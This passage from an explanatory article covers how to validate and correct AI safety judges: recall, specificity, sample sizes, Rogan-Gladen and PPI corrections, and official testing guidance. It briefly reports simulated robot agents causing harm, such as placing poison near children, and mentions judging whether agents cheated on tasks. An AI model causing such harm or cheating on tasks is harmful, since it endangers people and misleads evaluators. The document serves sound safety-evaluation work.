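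KIVA reached 73.5% agreement with human labels on physical errors, compared with 58.4% for the best VLM judge. Two people rated each video on a three-point scale, and an expert resolved their disagreements. The comparison somewhat favours KIVA because Le Thien and colleagues set its cut-off using human labels. KIVA also cannot assess whether contact between objects is realistic, which is often what matters for an injury.

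### Near misses and severity

A yes-or-no harm condition treats a knife that passes 1 cm from a hand the same as one that never leaves the drawer, although LBJ-Bench does count some near misses as harm. A bottle that the robot leaves sticking out over the edge of a cabinet above a baby meets the harm condition even if it never falls, as does a closed medicine bottle within 10 cm of a baby. A simulator could also record how close a dangerous object came to a person and how fast it was moving, so that testers could report near misses separately.

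Counting all harm equally can change which agent looks safest. Poisoning scenes, in which the robot puts medicine or cleaning fluid near food or within reach of a child or pet, make up 25 of the 91 hazardous scenes. They account for most of the harm caused by the three agents below. The middle column is calculated from the published rates for each category.

| Agent | Harm in all scenes | Harm without poisoning scenes | Harm in poisoning scenes |
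|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 23.8% | 10.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 26.0% | 7.6% | 74.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 39.2% | 18.2% | 94.7% |

Gemini 4 Argon caused less harm than Claude Fable 5.2 overall but more in the scenes without poisons. The poison scenes belong in the evaluation because poisoning can be fatal, but placing a closed bottle of poison near a child is less likely to injure the child than hitting them with a door. A single harm rate does not separate the likelihood of an injury from its severity.

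*HomeSafe-Bench* grades severity on four levels. Injury levels range from needing no medical care to life-threatening, and damage levels depend on the cost of repair. Pu and colleagues found that smaller models tended to overestimate severity, while some mid-sized models underestimated it.

Differences in the instructions may explain some of these errors. The human annotators' criteria gave repair costs in Chinese yuan, but the models' prompt didn't specify a currency. A model that assumed dollars would put many repairs in too low a category. Unlike the annotators' criteria, the prompt also placed any fire or electrical hazard to property at the highest level, so a model that followed the prompt could appear to overestimate the danger.

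### From simulation to real robots

Small visual differences can change what a robot does. Rasouli and colleagues reran RLC with its published model and settings, and its scores on three of 50 tasks differed from the official ones by more than 27%. They suggest slight changes in lighting, shadows or the appearance of objects caused the differences. A real kitchen would differ from the simulator much more, so a harm rate measured in simulation may not hold there, even if the software detected every simulated harm correctly.

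Real people also behave differently from simulated victims. In *IS-Bench*, only the robot's actions change the scene, so nobody walks into the robot's path. A real child might reach for a hot pan or pull away from it.

Agents may also act differently because a scene does not look real. In early tests of LBJ-Bench, they often called the baby a doll before acting on it, so the researchers added a sentence stating that everything in the images was real. A stronger version, which specified that people, babies and animals were living beings, reduced harm from 37.4% to 30.4%. The agents may have treated some victims as toys, in which case the simulation would overstate the harm they would do to real people. But the stronger sentence could also have reduced harm by reminding them to look for victims.

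A tester with a real robot does not have a record of every object's position. Force sensors can detect a collision, and a thermometer can show whether a pan is hot, but someone has to install them where the harm might happen. For other harms, the tester has to inspect the room afterwards or have people or a model judge the video. *Look Before You Jump In* describes an earlier benchmark, RoboHarm, which had only five tasks and included tests on a real robot. A language model or a person decided whether harm had occurred.

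## How to test a judge and correct its scores

A judge's recall and specificity can change with the material, the policy and the system under test, so a tester has to measure them on cases like those the judge will grade. The same procedure works for chat answers, agents' logs and robot videos:

1. State the claim that the score must support.
2. Define harm and list the evidence needed to recognise it.
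3. Collect harmful, harmless and borderline cases, including some that the judge passed.
4. Have people label the original material without seeing the judge's verdicts.
5. Make matched pairs of cases that change only the danger or only the surface.
6. Report the results separately for each modality and kind of harm.
7. Repeat the test when the judge or the tested system changes.

The tester can then use the measured error rates to correct the harm rate that the judge reports.

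### The claim and the evidence

What the tester needs to know about the judge depends on the claim.

| Claim | What to measure |
|---|---|
| This robot causes harm in fewer than 2% of kitchen tasks | Recall and specificity on this robot's kitchen tasks |
| System A causes less harm than system B | Recall and specificity on each system separately |
| The judge finds most harmful logs so that people can review them | Recall, and how many false alarms people would have to read |

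The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises testers to define what they are measuring before they start, state what the definition leaves out and measure each part of it separately. A test of harm caused by a kitchen robot, for example, might measure burns, cuts and property damage separately.

The judge must also receive the evidence that the definition requires. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) warns that the test software must not leave out significant parts of an agent's record. For example, a judge cannot decide whether an agent cheated on a task without the full instructions the agent received.

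Before testing the judge, a tester can quickly check whether it will have enough evidence. One person judges a few cases using only the material the judge will receive, and another judges the same cases using all the available evidence. If the first person cannot tell the harmful cases from the harmless ones, a better prompt or model probably won't help, and the tester needs to give the judge more evidence.

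### Choosing and labelling cases

Almost any judge will do well on plain refusals and open threats, so the test set also needs borderline cases. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, recommend choosing records of different lengths and records that barely passed or failed. They also advise choosing extra cases from rare but important categories, such as mental health crises that make up only 5% of conversations.

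Keyword searches are a poor way to find harmful cases for testing a judge. When Dubois, Zorer and colleagues searched agents' logs for refusals using "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", they found a few, but reading the logs revealed others that used none of these words. A set of harmful cases found by keyword would leave out harm described in ordinary language, which may also be harder for a judge to recognise.

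People should label the original material, which may mean watching the whole video, running the code or inspecting the files. They should not see the judge's verdict, because they may defer to it. At least two people should label each case independently, with a "maybe" option for cases where more than one answer is reasonable.

The tester should not reuse cases used to develop the judge's prompt in the final test, since the prompt may suit those cases unusually well. The Network suggests using two to five items for a first look, 70% to 80% for adjustments and the rest for the final result, but says the number of items matters more than the percentages. Its advice is for tests of a model's abilities, but the same reasoning applies to a judge's prompt.

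### How many cases to label

For a simple random sample, the number of harmful cases needed to estimate recall is:

cases needed = 1.96² × recall × (1 − recall) ÷ margin of error²

If recall is near 0.80, a tester needs about 246 harmful cases (3.84 × 0.16 ÷ 0.0025) to get a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 5 percentage points. If only 5% of responses are harmful, people would have to label about 4,900 random responses to find that many. Halving the margin of error would take four times as many labels.

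Harmless cases are easier to find, but the tester may need more of them when harm is rare. Estimating a specificity near 99% to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500 harmless cases.

Stratified sampling reduces the number of cases people need to label by dividing the cases into groups and labelling a larger share of cases in the groups where harm is more common. Suppose a judge has flagged 1,350 of 10,000 responses. People label 300 of the flagged responses and 600 of the 8,650 that passed, chosen at random within each group.

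| Group | Responses | Labelled | Labelled harmful | Estimated harmful in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 300 | 89 | 400 |
| Passed | 8,650 | 600 | 7 | 101 |
| Total | 10,000 | 900 | 96 | 501 |

The labelled sample overrepresents flagged responses, so the tester has to reweight it. Each labelled response in the flagged group represents 4.5 responses (1,350 ÷ 300), and each one in the passed group represents about 14.4. With weighting, the estimated harm rate is 5.0% and estimated recall is 80% (400 ÷ 501). Without it, the estimated harm rate would be 10.7% and estimated recall would be 93% (89 ÷ 96).

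The estimate of recall is still imprecise because it depends on only seven misses. Allowing for chance in that number gives a range of roughly 66% to 91%. The tester could narrow the range by labelling more passed responses, especially those that a second judge flags, and weighting that group separately. If people labelled only flagged responses, as in the coin-flip study, the tester could not estimate recall.

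A detector that misses nothing in a test may still miss some cases in use. The software for LBJ-Bench, the set of simulated kitchen scenes, detected harm in all 91 hazardous scenes when researchers forced each into its goal state. But a detector that misses 3.2% of cases has about a 5% chance (0.968⁹¹) of catching 91 independent cases in a row. A perfect result on 91 cases is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a miss rate of up to about 3%. The miss rate could be higher for harms that differ from those in the sample.

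These calculations assume that errors are independent, but a judge often repeats its errors on similar cases. In Zhu's test of science answers, the judge made 85 errors in 1,800 verdicts, and 25 of them came from five of the 130 checklist items. Treating every verdict as independent would give a 95% interval of about 3.7% to 5.7% for the error rate. Zhu instead resampled whole questions, which kept related errors together, and got 2.6% to 6.9%. A safety tester can likewise resample all the responses to one request, or all the videos from one scene, as a group.

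### Matched pairs and separate results

Testers can make matched pairs, like the versions of the charcoal grill advice, in any modality.

| Material | A change to the danger | A change to the surface only |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Delete recent files instead of old ones | Rename the variables |
| Agent's log and environment | Add an outsider to an email group | Change the group's name |
| Sound | Replace a warning with a threat in the same voice | Add quiet background noise |
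| Robot scene | Put a child's hand in the arm's path | Change the colour of the wall |

Matched pairs are unusually hard for a judge, so testers should report results on them separately and not use them to estimate error rates on ordinary cases.

Testers should also report recall and specificity separately for each modality and kind of harm, with the number of cases and a confidence interval. Suppose a judge catches 95% of 900 harmful texts and 40% of 100 harmful videos. Its overall recall is 89.5%, which would be badly misleading if the tested system mostly produced video. Overall recall can also hide differences between kinds of harm, since a judge may recognise violence well and manipulation poorly.

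Replacing the judge requires less new labelling than changing the tested system. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, notes that a tester can run a new judge on cases that people have already labelled. A new tested system produces new responses, so people have to label at least some of them to check whether the judge's old error rates still hold. A provider can also change how it runs a model without changing the model's name. The Network recommends keeping the judge's logs and recording the model version, provider and settings, which makes such changes easier to find.

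### Correcting the reported rate

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect medical test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to judges. It starts from the earlier formula for the reported rate:

reported rate = recall × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

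Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

reported rate = (1 − specificity) + (recall + specificity − 1) × true rate

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (recall + specificity − 1)

In the earlier table of 1,000 responses, the judge had a recall of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, and it reported a harm rate of 13.5%. The corrected rate is (0.135 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.035 ÷ 0.70 = 5%, which matches the true rate. The numerator subtracts the 10% of responses that the judge would flag even if none were harmful. The denominator adjusts for how much more often it flags harmful responses (80%) than harmless ones (10%).

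*A Coin Flip for Safety* used a simpler correction, multiplying each attack success rate by the judge's precision. For the same judge, this gives 13.5% × 0.296, or 4%. It removes the false alarms but does not add back the harmful responses the judge missed. Dividing the result by recall would add them back and give 5%.

Precision also depends on how common harm is, so precision measured on one system is a poor guide to precision on another. If the next system responds harmfully only 1% of the time, the same judge will flag 10.7% of its responses. Multiplying that by the old precision gives 3.2%, more than three times the true rate. The Rogan-Gladen correction gives 1%, if recall and specificity have not changed.

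If the judge's recall or specificity has changed, this correction can be badly wrong. Suppose the tester moves from text to images and the judge's specificity falls from 0.90 to 0.85. With recall still 0.80 and a true rate of 5%, the judge now reports 18.25%. A tester who uses the old specificity will calculate a corrected rate of (0.1825 − 0.10) ÷ 0.70, or 11.8%, more than twice the true rate.

The corrected rate can also be negative. If the judge reports 8%, the formula gives −2.9%. A small negative result can arise by chance, and Lee and colleagues cut their intervals off at zero. A large negative result suggests that the judge raises fewer false alarms on the new material than it did in testing. The tester should then measure specificity again instead of reporting a harm rate of zero.

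### How uncertain the corrected rate is

A confidence interval for the corrected rate has to include the uncertainty in recall and specificity, which the tester estimated from a limited number of labels. Lee and colleagues use this approximation:

variance = (A + B + C) ÷ (recall + specificity − 1)²

- A = reported rate × (1 − reported rate) ÷ number of judge verdicts
- B = (1 − true rate)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) ÷ number of harmless cases labelled
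- C = true rate² × recall × (1 − recall) ÷ number of harmful cases labelled

The 95% interval is the corrected rate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of the variance. The table below applies this formula to the judge whose measured rate was 13.5% on 1,000 responses. It leaves out the small adjustments that Lee and colleagues add for limited samples.

| Cases labelled to measure the judge's errors | 95% interval for the true rate |
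|---|---|
| Recall and specificity known exactly | 2% to 8% |
| 1,000 harmless and 246 harmful | 1% to 9% |
| 180 harmless and 20 harmful | 0% to 12% |
| 100 harmless and 100 harmful | 0% to 14% |

With 200 labels, the interval is narrower if most of the labelled cases are harmless, because nearly all the responses in the test are harmless and so uncertainty about false alarms matters more than uncertainty about misses. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten harmless and ten harmful cases first, then using the results to decide how to divide the rest.

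Ignoring this uncertainty can make a confidence interval almost useless. In Lee and colleagues' simulations, a judge correctly identified 90% of positive cases and 70% of negative ones. The usual interval around its reported rate almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values where false positives and false negatives cancelled out. The corrected interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time.

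The correction divides by recall + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J, which is 0.70 for the judge above. If recall and specificity were both 0.60, J would be 0.20, and the correction would multiply any error in the numerator by five. When J is zero, the judge flags harmful and harmless cases at the same rate, and no correction is possible.

### Combining many verdicts with a few human labels

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) estimates the judge's average error directly, without estimating recall and specificity first. People label a random sample of the responses in the test, and the tester calculates:

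PPI estimate = judge's rate on the unlabelled responses − (judge's rate − human rate) on the labelled sample

Suppose the judge flags 14% of 1,000 unlabelled responses. In a random sample of 200 other responses from the same test, it flags 27 (13.5%) and people label 10 as harmful (5%). On that labelled sample, the judge's rate is 8.5 points too high, so the PPI estimate is 14% minus 8.5 points, or 5.5%.

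A refined version, PPI++, gives the judge less influence when its verdicts are less informative:

PPI++ estimate = human rate + weight × (judge's rate on unlabelled responses − judge's rate on labelled responses)

A weight of about 0.24 minimizes the variance here, so the estimate is 5% + 0.24 × 0.5 points, or 5.1%. If the judge's verdicts were unrelated to harm, the best weight would be zero and the estimate would use only the human labels.

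Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction for large samples drawn at random from the same source. The next table shows approximate margins of error in percentage points, calculated from the published variance formulas for a true harm rate of 5%, a recall of 80%, 1,000 unlabelled responses and 200 random human labels.

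| Method | Specificity 90% | Specificity 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | ±3.0 | ±3.0 |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±6.8 | ±2.9 |
| PPI | ±4.8 | ±2.4 |
| PPI++ | ±2.8 | ±2.1 |

With a specificity of 90%, the judge adds very little, and the tester would get a better estimate from the 200 human labels alone than from the Rogan-Gladen correction. With a specificity of 99%, PPI++ gives an estimate about as precise as 420 human labels would alone. The margins are approximate because a sample of 200 would contain only about ten harmful responses.

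PPI requires the labelled responses to be a random sample of the test, or to be weighted to correct for unequal sampling. If the tester used a labelled set in which half the cases were harmful, the judge would flag 45% of it and people 50%. PPI would add the five-point difference and raise the reported 13.5% to 18.5%. The Rogan-Gladen correction would still give 5%. It requires only that the judge's recall and specificity be the same in the labelled set as in the test, so it suits a separate set with extra harmful cases.

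### Comparing two systems

When a tester compares two systems, the judge's errors measured on one may not apply to the other. Fiedler tested this on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, where the judge assessed whether answers were correct. In biology, Gemma 3 12B's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's.

| Estimate based on Mistral Large's verdicts | Gemma's lead over Qwen | 95% interval |
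|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, same error rates for both | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| PPI++, separate labels for each | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made the error much worse. PPI++ put the right model ahead but exaggerated its lead. The judge's J was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, so the tester had a clear warning that the results might be unreliable.

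Failing to find a difference in the judge's errors is not enough to justify sharing error rates between systems, particularly when the systems are close. In mathematics, the intervals for the difference in J included zero and the two models were almost equally accurate, but the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Fiedler advises testers to weaken their claim when these checks show problems, and not to choose whichever correction gives the best result.

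*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes another way to find such differences, which is to fit a single statistical model to scores from people and judges. The model has terms for who gave the score, which system wrote the response and features such as the response's length. It can estimate whether a judge favours one system or longer answers while also estimating the systems' quality. The model still needs human scores on enough of the responses to separate the judge's bias from a real difference in quality.

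### The Judge Card

Weng and colleagues propose a standard summary called a Judge Card, which benchmark developers would publish alongside the judge's accuracy. It reports the Policy Invariance Score and its three components. It also lists the model version, the test date, the number of reruns, the output format the software requires from the judge, and how the software reads that output.

The proposed card mainly describes how the judge responds to its policy. A judge could respond consistently and still miss much of the harm, so a more useful card would add the results of the validation procedure. The example below uses the earlier sample of 900 labels, and its other entries are invented.

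| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Rate of dangerous medical advice in system A's English replies |
| Judge | Model version, prompt, full policy and test date |
| Human labels | 300 flagged and 600 passed responses, each labelled by two people |
| Recall | 80% (about 66% to 91%) |
| Specificity | 90% (about 89% to 91%) |
| Changes after equivalent rewording | 3% more than on identical reruns |
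| Responses without a verdict | None |
| Harm rate | 13.5% reported by the judge, 5.0% after weighting the labels (4% to 6%) |
| Untested uses | Images, sound, other languages and other systems |

The corrected rate here comes directly from the weighted labels, so it needs no further correction. Without the last entry, a reader may assume that the error rates apply to any material the judge can accept.

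### Official guidance

Government bodies have begun publishing advice on automated testing, but much of it covers safety judges only indirectly. The Network's July 2026 guidance recommends validating judges against human judgements on a representative sample, using several judges or rubrics, and considering methods such as PPI. It does not specify how many cases to label or how accurate a judge must be. It also excludes tests of AI agents, attempts to get around safeguards, and measurements of how a model tends to behave, which together make up much of safety testing.

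In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft, AI 800-2, and accepted comments on it until March 31. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers how to choose, run and report benchmark tests of language models and agents. A later NIST report, AI 800-3, uses results from 22 models on three benchmarks to illustrate a statistical method that in many cases measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

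NIST has since drafted the TEVV-Athlon Framework, a four-stage method that organisations can use to design their own tests. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) reports that the framework is meant to extend to agents and systems that handle several kinds of material, so it could suit the cases the Network leaves out.

Singapore's guidance is also voluntary. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) includes advice on choosing an evaluator and on retesting, and draws on tests by more than 30 companies. It covers applications that generate text and leaves the new concerns raised by agents and multimodal systems to later work. It sets no universal pass mark, because a medical application must be more accurate than one that answers general customer enquiries.

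The European Union goes further for some developers. The Network notes that the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires them to show that their evaluations have internal validity, external validity (whether results hold under real conditions) and reproducibility. A developer that relies on a judge would need evidence about the judge's errors to show the first two convincingly.

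### Whether validation is worth the cost

Testers use judges because human labels are expensive, so a procedure that requires hundreds of labels may seem to defeat the purpose. If two people each spend two minutes on 900 responses, the work takes 60 hours. Long agent logs and videos would take much longer, and experts cost more than ordinary labellers. Dev and colleagues found judges about as accurate as non-expert graders and cheaper, so they recommend using judges to replace or assist those graders in large tests. Their comparison did not cover safety.

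The calculations above suggest that cost is a better reason to avoid poor judges than to skip validation. For a tester who only wants one harm rate, the cheapest reliable method can be to label a random sample without using a judge. Under Lee and colleagues' formula, with a harm rate of 5%, a recall of 80% and unlimited judge verdicts, the Rogan-Gladen correction is more precise than human labels alone only when specificity is above about 98%.

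Lee and colleagues also compared seven judges with human votes on pairs of chatbot answers. None was accurate enough for its corrected verdicts to beat using human labels alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on an easier set.

A judge can still reduce the number of labels needed by helping to choose which cases people read. In the stratified example, 900 labels are enough to estimate the harm rate to within about one percentage point, while a simple random sample would need about 1,750. Judges are also useful for finding rare cases and for testing many versions of a system, as long as people keep checking a sample from each version.

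### When to use something else

A judge should be able to return "not enough information" when it lacks the fact that decides the case. Weng and colleagues cite Trust-or-Escalate, a method with a mathematical guarantee in which a judge abstains when its confidence is too low. The method does not help with missing evidence when the judge is confident but wrong about what happened outside the log or the frame.

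A harm rate has to account for cases on which the judge gives no verdict. Suppose a judge finds 40 harmful cases among 1,000 and gives no verdict on 100. Even if all its verdicts are right, the true rate could be anywhere from 4% to 14%. If people label a random 50 of the 100 and find six harmful, the tester can estimate that 12 of the 100 are harmful, which makes the total rate 5.2%.

People should also review cases where a mistake would be serious, where judges disagree, or where the policy requires specialist knowledge. They still need to label some cases the judge confidently passed, because those may contain errors that every judge makes. If J is low for a whole modality or kind of harm, more verdicts won't fix the problem, and the tester should use human labels or report no rate for that group.

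A state check is the better choice when the tester can specify the harm as a condition in the environment and observe it reliably. Testers don't need a language model to determine whether an agent deleted a protected file or a robot touched a hot pan to someone's hand. The Network similarly advises testers to weigh model-based graders against rule-based ones, taking into account the output's complexity. A state check needs its own harmful and harmless test cases, including some where the harm happens in a way its designer did not expect. A judge or a person can then assess what the check cannot measure, such as whether an agent threatened the owner of a file it left untouched.
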